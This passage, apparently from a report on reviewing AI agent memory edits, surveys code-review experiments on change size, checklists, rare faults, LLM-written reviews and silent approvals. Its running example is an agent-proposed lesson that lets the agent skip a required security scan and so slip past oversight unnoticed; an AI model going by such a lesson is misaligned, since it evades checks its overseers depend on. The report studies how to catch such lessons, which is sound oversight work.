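Two conflicting lessons are a delocalised defect. "Run reports on the test database" and "Run monthly reports on the live database" are each reasonable, and a reviewer can see the problem only by considering them together. A reviewer of agent memory may be worse off than the participants in this experiment, who could see everything they needed within the change. A diff shows the new lesson and perhaps a few lines around it. The older lesson may be 150 lines away or in a different file, and the reviewer might have approved it months ago.

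Good working memory cannot help a reviewer with an existing lesson that isn't on the screen. The system would have to search for lessons on the same subject and show them beside the new one. Memorywire could do this when it compares each proposal with the existing memory.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether it helps to put related parts of a change next to each other. Each participant reviewed the two larger changes in different orders, one of which their theory predicted would be easier to follow. When the parts of each file stayed together, participants found a median of 8.7 faults an hour with that order and 5.5 with the other. Only 18 people took part in that comparison, and the difference could be due to chance. When the order could mix parts of different files, the median was higher with the order predicted to be easier, but the average was higher with the other.

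The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but had only 50, so their result is inconclusive. The case for showing conflicting lessons together doesn't depend on this result, because a reviewer who never sees the older lesson can't notice the conflict by reading the diff.

### Larger changes and shorter reading time per line

The same experiment gives better evidence on change size than the Cisco records, because the researchers knew about the faults they had planted and the few already in the code. The times per line below are the average review time divided by the number of lines shown.

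| Change | Lines shown | Faults present | Average review time | Time per line | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 8.5 minutes | 16 seconds | 59% |
| Larger, new search feature | 233 | 10 | 26.9 minutes | 7 seconds | 35% |
| Larger, reorganised code | 490 | 9 | 23.9 minutes | 3 seconds | 35% |

The faults in the small change may have been easier to find, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often participants found one type of fault, values passed in the wrong order, in changes of different sizes. In the small change, 76% of participants found it. The 490-line change contained two faults of this type, and between 32% and 40% of participants found each one, depending on the fault and on whether they reviewed that change second or third.

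This is a large drop, and the researchers' tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but size may not explain all of it. Everyone reviewed the small change first, when they may have been fresher but had less practice. The small change also had only three parts, so the two halves of the fault were almost next to each other.

Reading time probably explains much of the difference. Participants spent about three times as long on the larger changes as on the small one, but those changes had roughly 8 and 16 times as many lines. This fits the idea that reviewers spread a limited amount of time over whatever they receive. If the larger changes had overloaded working memory, performance should have dropped most among participants with low working-memory scores, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They could not determine whether participants were overloaded or just made less effort.

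The two larger changes had the same detection rate, even though reviewers spent less than half as much time per line on one of them. Much of the 490-line change was code that had been moved, which is quicker to check than new code. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to how much work a review involves, and so is the number of lessons.

Reviewers in this experiment found an average of 15.7 faults an hour in the small change but 9.5 in the larger ones, whereas reviewers in the Cisco study seemed to find faults at a steady pace whatever the size of the change. It is hard to tell whether size caused the drop or the larger changes just contained harder faults.

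### Splitting a change into parts

If large changes lead to shallow reading, splitting them is an obvious remedy. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 developers and students. The change added the code that controls one of the enemies in a version of Pac-Man and reorganised some existing code. It covered about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers planted three faults in it. Half of the participants received the whole change in one pull request, while the others received it in two, each with a single purpose.

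Splitting the change did not help people find more faults. The 14 people who reviewed the whole change found 20 of a possible 42 faults, or 48%, and those who reviewed it in two parts found 17, or 40%. Chance could easily produce a difference this size. Median review time was also similar, at about 14 minutes for the single pull request and 13 for the pair. These results fit the idea that splitting helps only if it gets people to spend longer reviewing, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

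False alarms did fall, from six to one. In one, a reviewer of the combined change complained that a variable was never used, when it controlled how often a loop ran. Di Biase and colleagues compared the groups on more than a dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so this difference, which is based on seven comments, needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

If the finding holds up, it matters for agent memory, because a false alarm there can lead a reviewer to discard a sound lesson. A system could group edits by subject, so that a reviewer judges all the lessons about invoices before those about testing. Splitting these groups further might remove useful context. In the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, more than 60% of the files in two- or three-file changes later received bug fixes, compared with only 35% of the files in ten-file changes. They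 suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. The evidence is weak because their measure of missed bugs is loose, but a single lesson with no record of the task behind it also gives a reviewer too little context.

### One, two or four reviewers

Usually only one person approves a memory edit. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested how much the number of reviewers matters, using a project in which Lucent developers were writing a compiler for the company's telephone switching system. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned each new piece of code to one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams. The experiment covered 88 inspections, and the pieces averaged about 300 lines.

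The faults were real and their total number was unknown, so the researchers had to compare defect density. Random assignment makes that comparison fairer than it was at Cisco, because each group should receive code of similar quality on average.

Teams of two and four did equally well, but single reviewers found so many fewer faults that the researchers and the project's managers stopped using them early in 1995 to protect the product. The paper's abstract reports no significant influence on detection overall, but that is not evidence that one reviewer is enough.

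Only seven inspections had one reviewer and a single session, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The timing probably didn't cause the poor result, because these inspections took place in the earlier part of the project, when inspections generally found more faults per thousand lines.

Two people who inspected the code in separate sessions found about as many faults as two who worked as a team. Reviewers rarely noticed the same faults while preparing individually, so a second person mostly added new ones. Going from two reviewers to four brought no measurable gain, perhaps partly because people in larger meetings dismissed more of the issues that individuals had raised, some of which may have been real faults.

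Who the reviewers are may matter more than how they organise the work. In a later analysis of inspections, Porter and other colleagues found that the reviewers, the code's authors and the code itself accounted for much more of the variation in faults found than the structure of the process did. *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, by Baum and Schneider, quotes this analysis.

For an important memory edit, the best second reviewer is therefore probably someone who knows different things from the first. For the invoice lesson, the user who saw the task and someone who maintains the billing service would pair well. They could review the edit separately, which is easier to arrange than a meeting. Using a second reviewer would still take two people's time, so a team might reserve it for lessons about payments or security.

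### Three problems called fatigue

People use "fatigue" for at least three problems in review. Attention may fade during a single session or over a working day. Even well-rested reviewers may miss faults because faults are rare. The remedies differ, since a break may help someone whose attention has faded but does not make faults less rare.

Code review experiments have tested only indirectly whether reviewers get worse during a session. The drop in detection for the last file could be a sign of tiredness, but the whole change had only about 250 lines, and some participants may just have wanted to finish. Reviewers may also have declined in Baum and colleagues' experiment, where participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first of the two larger changes and 21 minutes on the second, and the number of faults they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0.

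These averages work out to about 7 faults an hour in the first larger review and nearly 9 in the second. People seem to have stopped sooner in the second, but there is no sign that they noticed less while reading. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to find the easiest faults first, which makes short reviews look efficient. Another 13 people gave up during the second larger review, and they may have been the most tired.

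None of these experiments assigned some people to review for half an hour and others for two hours, so they cannot confirm the one-hour limit from the Cisco study. As evidence that concentration fades, Baum and Schneider cite two inspection studies from the 1990s, one of them by the researchers who studied Lucent. But tiredness is only one of several possible reasons why the gains from preparation levelled off in the Lucent records.

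There is even less evidence on whether reviewers get worse over a working day. Baum and colleagues asked participants how many hours they had worked that day and how fit they felt. Both answers correlated only weakly with the number of faults they found (−0.08 in each case). But participants in the online version could choose when to take part, and someone exhausted after a long day would be unlikely to start an experiment that took about an hour and a half. A proper test would assign the time of day at random, which none of these experiments did.

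### When faults are rare

Planted-fault experiments are poorly suited to studying how people review when faults are rare, because researchers must plant enough faults to get measurable results. The three changes from jEdit contained between 3 and 10 faults each, and one participant said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". People who keep finding faults have a good reason to keep looking. Baum and colleagues recommend studying whether such high fault densities distort the results.

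The clearest evidence that people miss rare targets more often comes from visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may have been slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared in their task when people could correct their previous answer. People who answer "no" almost every time may press the key before they have finished looking, and some realise it a moment later. An undo button for approved lessons would be a simple safeguard against the same kind of slip.

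The percentages from visual search don't carry over to reviewing lessons, because someone looking for a tool knows roughly what it looks like and decides within seconds, while a faulty lesson may look exactly like a sound one. But the conditions that produce the effect could easily arise in lesson review. If an agent proposes three lessons a day and one in fifty is faulty, the reviewer will meet a faulty lesson about once every 17 days. By then they will have approved dozens of sound lessons in a row, and approving the next one without much thought will usually be right.

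An experiment in which half the lessons are faulty could therefore overstate how well reviewers would do in everyday use. A more realistic test would mix a few faulty lessons into a long series of sound ones, but it would need many more participants or much longer sessions to collect enough misses.

Research on visual search also suggests a possible remedy. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity made people less willing to report a target but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped them search properly when targets became rare again.

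A memory system could do something similar by occasionally showing the reviewer a deliberately faulty lesson and telling them afterwards whether they caught it. The system would have to keep these test lessons out of the agent's memory even if the reviewer approved them. The results would also give the team a detection rate from ordinary work, at least for the kinds of fault it planted.

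## Experiments on instructions, checklists and machine-written comments

The experiments on file order and change size altered the material that reviewers received. Researchers can also keep the material the same and change the help that comes with it, for example by adding an instruction to look for one kind of fault, a checklist (a written list of questions to answer about each change), or comments from another person or a language model. Any of these would be easy to add to a screen where people approve memory edits. A short instruction is the easiest to add and has the best evidence behind it.

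### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. The code contained two planted security faults. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method (a "hash") that attackers can break quickly.

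The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received only a general request to review the code. The other three were also told that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of those three received a checklist.

| Help given | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request only | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
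| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the paper, the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a fault. As in the file-order experiment, this is a ratio of odds and not of detection rates. With both faults and all three instructed groups combined, the calculation is:

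odds with the general request = 8 found ÷ 58 missed = 0.14

odds with the security instruction = 127 found ÷ 107 missed = 1.19

1.19 ÷ 0.14 = about 8.5

The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a far larger effect than any in the experiments on order or size.

People in the first group often explained they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code. Three said finding the weak hash wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". The only person in this group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging card numbers.

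Someone reviewing the scan lesson could likewise assume that somebody else decides when to run the scan. An instruction such as "Look for lessons that let the agent skip a check" would point them to the problem.

We don't know how long such an instruction would keep working. Participants read theirs just before a single review, whereas reviewers may stop noticing a sentence that appears above every memory edit for months. The experiment also couldn't measure whether concentrating on security made people miss other problems, because the researchers had tried to remove all other problems from the code.

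### What the checklists added

Both checklists contained an item relevant to each planted fault, and the software warned participants who tried to finish with items unanswered. Even so, neither checklist significantly improved detection compared with the instruction alone.

Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. One participant had overlooked the log at first and wrote that "after seeing that item in the checklist I went back to check again". But others read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it, and some didn't know enough to use it. One participant who missed the weak hash explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A checklist can remind a reviewer to consider the hashing method, but that reminder won't help a reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe.

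The groups were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from checklists. For the weak hash, the tailored checklist group did seven percentage points better than the group with only the instruction, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 28 points better.

### Checklists for inexperienced reviewers

Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested checklists with 67 professional developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom rarely reviewed code. The experiment used the same three jEdit changes as Baum and colleagues. One group had no aid and another had an 18-item checklist. A third had a guided version of the checklist, which took them through the code one class and method at a time and required them to mark each item as checked before continuing.

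The table gives the average detection rate in each group. The number of finds is calculated from these averages, and each find is one person noticing one fault.

| Change | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 lines, 3 faults | 7.4% (6 finds) | 13.6% (9 finds) | 20.0% (9 finds) |
| 490 lines, 9 faults | 8.5% (20 finds) | 7.4% (12 finds) | 5.9% (8 finds) |
| 233 lines, 10 faults | 1.2% (3 finds) | 4.0% (8 finds) | 2.3% (3 finds) |

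Participants in the earlier experiment found between 35% and 59% of the same faults. The developers in this one apparently had trouble understanding the code. After the 490-line change, they correctly answered an average of 1.45 out of 4 questions about it.

The researchers suggest that guidance helps with simple changes and an ordinary checklist with complex ones, but the counts are weak evidence for this. The ordinary checklist's advantage on the 233-line change was eight finds against three, and the researchers treated some results as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%. The guided checklist's advantage on the small change disappeared once they allowed for stress, review time and hours already worked that day. The evidence that it slowed reviewers was clearer, as those who used it averaged 82 minutes on the three reviews, compared with 51 minutes for those with no aid.

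The researchers also asked whether checklists work by reducing cognitive load, the amount of working memory a task takes up. Participants rated how difficult each review was and how much effort they put into it. On the 233-line change, the checklist group reported a load about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. But on the small change, people who reported a higher load found more faults, perhaps because they were trying harder. Making a review feel easier may therefore not be a good goal in itself.

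### Checklists for students

Studies of students have found more favourable results for checklists, according to a summary by Braz and colleagues. Rong and colleagues found evidence that checklists help guide students through a review. Oladele and Adedayo reported that undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms.

Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, asked 20 final-year students at the University of Ibadan to review a 156-line program for matrix arithmetic with 18 planted errors. Half of the students had a checklist. The study reported no difference between the two groups.

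The paper's statistical test did not compare the students individually. Akinola and Osofisan grouped them on paper into teams of one, two, three and four people who had never worked together, and then compared four team averages with four others. So few averages can reveal only a very large difference. The paper also prints each student's score, and those scores look quite different:

| | No checklist | Checklist |
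|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate | 45.6% | 33.3% |
| Average time | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Errors found per hour | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| False alarms, whole group | 30 | 29 |

Students with the checklist found 12 percentage points fewer of the errors than the other group. An ordinary t-test on the 20 scores gives a probability of about 0.005 that a gap this large would arise by chance. Both groups found errors at nearly the same pace, but the checklist group stopped 17 minutes sooner. They may have treated the last item on the list as the end of the job. With ten students in each group, the checklist group may also have happened to include more people in a hurry. Either way, the result is less favourable to checklists than the paper's conclusion that the two methods perform equally well.

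### Why the checklist studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared the checklist with. A checklist gives people specific questions and also tells them what kind of fault matters, so comparing it with no guidance measures both effects together. If Braz and colleagues had left out the group that received only the instruction, they would have reported that a security checklist raises detection of the password in the log from 3% to 46%, and would have credited the checklist with the instruction's effect.

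This explanation doesn't cover every result, because the Ibadan students without a checklist had no guidance either, and they did better. But they knew they were looking for errors in a short program with about one error in every nine lines, and people who are already looking for the right kind of fault gain little from a reminder.

How much a checklist or instruction helps also depends on what reviewers already know. Students who are learning to review may not know which problems to consider, and a list can help them. But a question about each method doesn't help someone who can't follow what the method does, which was the problem for the developers in India. The two security faults in Braz and colleagues' experiment also required different levels of knowledge. Anyone who thinks about security when reading the logging statement can see that a password shouldn't be there, while recognising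 the weak hash takes specific knowledge about MD5.

The scan lesson resembles the password in the log, because anyone who asks the right question can see the problem in its wording. The invoice lesson is more like the weak hash, because a checklist could prompt the reviewer to ask whether 20 is the right page size but could not supply the answer.

### Comments from an earlier reviewer

In most review tools, a second reviewer can see the first reviewer's comments. An existing comment might remind the second reviewer of a kind of fault they would otherwise overlook, or draw their attention away from everything else. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested both possibilities in *Primers or Reminders?* (2020) with 85 participants, most of them programmers.

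Each participant reviewed one of two short Java changes with three planted faults, two of one kind and one of another. Half saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching faults. The researchers then counted how many participants found the other matching fault and how many found the fault of a different kind.

The comment on the first change was about a missing value that would crash the program. Developers seldom check for missing values in a method's inputs, because they assume the calling code has already checked. The comment on the second change was about an error with an unusual input, which reviewers normally look for anyway.

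| Subject of the comment | Fault of the same kind found, without and with the comment | Fault of a different kind found, without and with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | 2 of 17 (12%) and 13 of 21 (62%) | 14 of 17 (82%) and 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Unusual input | 8 of 25 (32%) and 10 of 22 (45%) | 16 of 25 (64%) and 13 of 22 (59%) |

The comment about a fault that reviewers seldom consider had a large effect, similar to that of the security instruction, while the comment about a familiar fault had no clear effect. Both experiments suggest that a prompt helps most when it mentions something the reviewer wasn't already looking for.

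Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and do not distract people from other faults. The evidence that they do not distract is weak. In both changes, people who saw a comment found somewhat fewer faults of the other kind. For the first change, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of 43 percentage points to a gain of 11. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out that comments seriously narrow people's attention.

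These comments pointed out a real fault, whereas the author notes at Cisco explained the code, so we can't tell from this result whether those notes narrowed reviewers' attention. For agent memory, the finding suggests letting a second reviewer see some kinds of comment. If the first reviewer writes "This lesson skips a required check", the second may look for the same problem in other lessons. To avoid narrowing the second reviewer's attention, the system could show the comment only after that reviewer has read the edits once.

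### Reviews written by a language model

A language model can comment on every change before a person opens it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how these comments affect the reviewer. The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, and the researchers planted 48 problems in them, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors in logic.

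In a third of the reviews, developers worked without help. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, shorten or extend. In the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review themselves and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told participants that it was machine-generated.

| | No machine review | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
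|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and yet developers who started from them reported no more of these problems than developers who started from nothing. If the two had noticed problems independently, and the developers had kept every correct comment, the combined rate would have been about 71%:

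1 − (0.58 missed by GPT-4 × 0.50 missed by the developer) = 0.71

Part of the shortfall may arise because some problems are easy for everyone to spot. A developer and a model will often notice the same ones, so the true combined rate would be below 71%. But developers who started from a GPT-4 review also tended to stay with the lines it had flagged, while those without one commented on a wider variety of lines. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the machine reviews biased developers towards the places already marked.

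Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised. We can't tell how much of this was sound judgement and how much was deference, because the researchers included no false comments to test whether developers would reject them. The extra problems that GPT-4 contributed were mostly minor. Two outside developers gave them an average severity of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the problems that the researchers had planted.

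The machine-written reviews didn't save time either. Reviewers who started from one took longer on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Even when every comment was correct, reviewers still had to read the comments and check them against the code.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing a machine review only after the human reviewer has finished their own. This is sensible, but they didn't test it. With 24 reviews in each condition, their experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from the GPT-4 reviews.

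### Later work on machine help

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 42% is a poor guide to what a current model would find. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives more recent figures for models working without people. An earlier paper had reported that models asked to explain and fix code as well as judge it rejected, on average, 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag's models rejected 20.3% under the original scoring, but many of the supposedly correct programs had real defects. With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs, or 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, their fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews.

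These figures come from small benchmark programs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 42%. They do suggest that a person who starts from a current model's review may be closer to the condition with the complete review, where developers reported nearly everything. Following the model's comments then works well for the faults the model can find, but the reviewer may stop looking elsewhere and miss the rest. With agent memory, the missed faults could include the scan lesson, if the company's rule about scans isn't written anywhere the model can read.

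In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, tried one tool that showed a machine review at the start and another that answered questions on request. Overall they preferred the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference conflicts with Tufano and colleagues' advice, but it is weak evidence of how many faults they found, because people can misjudge what affects their reviewing, as most participants in the file-order experiment did.

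A reviewer of agent memory also knows that a machine wrote the lesson itself. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested the effect of that knowledge on code review by tracking participants' eyes. People had written all of the code, but some participants saw parts of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it any differently. A label that reads "written by the agent" is therefore unlikely to be much of a safeguard by itself.

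### A draft checklist for memory edits

The checklist below has one question for each of the six kinds of faulty lesson. The first two questions are based on evidence from code review, where prompts to consider a neglected kind of fault sharply raised detection, but nobody has shown that the same prompts work for lessons. The other four questions are conjecture.

| Question | Kind of fault | Basis |
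|---|---|---|
| Does the lesson let the agent skip a check, accept a lower standard or pursue a different goal? | Changing what the agent aims at | Evidence from code: the security instruction and the comment about a missing value |
| Could following the lesson expose private data, misdirect money or give someone access they shouldn't have? | Openly harmful | Evidence from code: the security instruction |
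| Which part of the task record shows that the lesson is true? | False | Conjecture |
| In what situation would following the lesson be a mistake? | Too general | Conjecture |
| Which stored lessons cover the same subject, and do any of them call for a different action? | In conflict with another lesson | Conjecture: faults that span two places can be hard to find, but no experiment here tested whether a question helps |
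| What would make the lesson untrue, and who would know when that happened? | Out of date | Conjecture |

The form of the questions is based more on published advice about checklists than on experiments. Akinola and Osofisan list recommendations that a checklist should fit on one page, use precise wording and hint at how to check each point. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues add that each item should require a specific answer. The last four questions therefore use "which", "what" or "who". A reviewer can tick "Is the lesson true?" without checking anything, but has to open the task record to name the relevant part of it.

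For the invoice lesson, the third question would send the reviewer to the task record, which shows that the agent stopped after five invoices. The first question should immediately expose the problem with the scan lesson. The last question can't reveal that a lesson will go out of date, but the answer names someone the system can ask later.

The conflict question works only if the system finds the related lessons and shows them beside the new one. Showing these lessons at the start is an exception to the advice to show machine help last, although a model's opinion on whether the lessons conflict can still come last.

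Asking all six questions about every edit would require 1,740 answers for the 290 lessons from IBM's tests, and reviewers would probably start to answer without thinking. It makes more sense to show the first question as a short instruction above every edit and keep the full list for lessons about payments, security or personal data. Reviewers should also be free to answer the questions in any order, because the guided checklist that enforced a sequence added half an hour without a clear benefit.

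A fair test of the checklist would compare it with that one instruction and with no help. It should also include good lessons, and lessons with faults that the instruction doesn't mention, to show whether people looking for skipped checks reject good lessons or overlook false ones.

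## Records and surveys of approval without close reading

Outside experiments, a reviewer can approve a change without reading it, and the review tool records the same approval either way. Reviewers can't catch faults in edits they haven't read, so how often they approve without reading matters as much as how well they review when they try.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed records come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. Its records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

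The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers active in April 2026 submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. More people were also submitting code, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

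The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which someone approves a change without writing anything, stayed near 50% of pull requests. Meanwhile, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

The number of silent approvals rose greatly even though the 50% figure held steady. The table shows the change for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025. The later figures are approximate because they combine rounded percentages with the growth in total volume.

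| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each person commented on about as many pull requests as before and silently approved about twice as many. He and colleagues also counted reviews per person and found that the median reviewer commented in about three a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of effort for close review, much like the participants in earlier experiments who spread their time more thinly over larger changes.

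Part of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The company kept up by closely reviewing fewer changes, not by reviewing them faster. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the final decision before the surge, and more than about 73 hours in 2026.

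This evidence comes from one company with unusually generous AI budgets and a public target. Its reviewers may have faced a steeper increase than most, so the fall may not be as large at other companies.

### What a silent approval shows

A reviewer who gives a silent approval may still have read every line and found nothing to say, or discussed the code with its author in person. In the sample of Cisco reviews, reviewers found no faults in 61% of cases, so even careful readers will often have nothing to report. Half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company already got a silent approval before the surge. A written comment is also weak evidence of close reading, since a remark about a variable name can take a few seconds.

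People commented on 44% of the pull requests they reviewed in early 2025 (39 of every 89) and 31% by April 2026 (21 of every 68). This decline is more informative than either rate alone. At the earlier rate, about 30% of all pull requests in April 2026 would have had a human comment, instead of 21%.

If anything, reviewers should have had more to comment on, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the company let the simplest changes bypass human review, the changes that people still reviewed would also have been harder on average. Hurried reading is therefore a plausible explanation for the missing comments, but an AI reviewer may also have often made the points a person would have made. The published figures can't separate these explanations because they don't show how long each reviewer spent reading.

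Reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on AI-written changes than on others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The decline in commented reviews seems to have come from the volume of work and the new review process.

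### Reverts and follow-up fixes

If reviewers had begun to miss many more serious faults, the company should have had more reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. But the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose, but by less than total pull requests per developer (1.4 times compared with 1.8 times in the researchers' model). In the one or two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

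This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because people usually notice when a change breaks a product and can revert it quickly. The result also makes sense if most of the missing comments would not have been about faults, as was true of most review comments at Microsoft. Automatic tests and the AI reviewer may have caught some of the faults that human reviewers would otherwise have pointed out.

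But both measures leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The check on follow-up fixes also misses repairs made by another developer, in another repository or more than two weeks later. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, which could be a sign of falling quality. He and colleagues had no data linking fixes to the original faults, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new AI-written code. They conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

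Agent memory has no ready equivalent of a revert. A revert is useful evidence because somebody noticed a problem, traced it to a change and left a record of undoing it. The deletion of a lesson is weaker evidence of a problem, because people and tidying programs also delete lessons that are duplicates or out of date. Many failures will never lead anyone back to a lesson. A user who notices missing invoices may tell the agent to try again and leave the invoice lesson in place. The scan lesson could go unnoticed for even longer, because skipping a security scan makes a task finish sooner and causes no visible failure until someone exploits a vulnerability.

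A memory system could provide better evidence by recording which lessons the agent read before each task and prompting for a reason whenever someone deletes one. It could also repeat some tasks without a particular lesson and compare the results. IBM's tests produced such evidence against the real version of the invoice lesson, but this comparison would expose the scan lesson only if the test of success checked whether the agent had run the scan.

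### Review records and later defects

The company's records cover less than a year after the surge began. Older research on open-source projects looked for a longer-term link between limited review and defects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined four releases of three projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They tested whether review in the six months before the release helped explain that number, after allowing for factors such as the amount of code, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors.

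The researchers first examined review coverage, the share of changes that someone had reviewed. Directories with higher coverage had fewer later defects, but the relationship was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, reviewers had covered every change in 1,201 directories, and 222 of these (18%) had defects after the release. Of the other 138 directories, 32 (23%) had defects. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

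McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at directories with full coverage and measured how people had reviewed the changes. One measure, the share of changes that went through without a comment from any team member other than the author, is close to silent approval. A higher share was associated with more later defects in all three releases that had enough data. Approval at more than 200 lines an hour and approval by the author alone were each a significant factor in only one release.

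In both Qt releases, the model predicted at least two later defects for an otherwise typical directory where more than 71% of changes had no discussion. But the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so these figures can overstate the number of defects predicted. A prediction of 1.1 defects, for example, became two.

The relationship was also fragile. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated a later version of the analysis on the original Qt data and then applied it to Google Chrome. Many of the measures overlap, so an analyst has to choose which ones to keep. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on that choice and varied from one release to the next. Models with no review measures fitted the data as well or better. The researchers discussed this with McIntosh, who thought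 review measures were unlikely to explain more of the variation than traditional ones.

Krutauz and colleagues also used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which measures are directly related and which are connected only through others. They found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. A team could therefore see more defects where people approve silently even if the silence did not cause them.

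These findings don't show that careful reading is useless. Teams may discuss risky changes more than safe ones, which would make discussion look less helpful than it is. The number of comments is also a poor measure of attention. In the experiments, people who read a change often found around a third to a half of the planted faults, while someone who approves the same change without reading it finds none. The defect records don't show how many of the approvals without comments came from reviewers who hadn't read the change.

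Reading a change doesn't guarantee that it is free of bugs either. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) found that 54% of reviewed changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, introduced bugs. The researchers identified these changes by tracing later bug fixes back to the change that had last altered the repaired lines, a method that sometimes identifies the wrong change. The 54% figure doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers missed, because a change counts towards it even if a reviewer caught four faults and missed only a fifth. The study also linked the quality of reviews to reviewers' workload and experience, so doubling the workload could make reviews worse.

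### What reviewers say about their own reading

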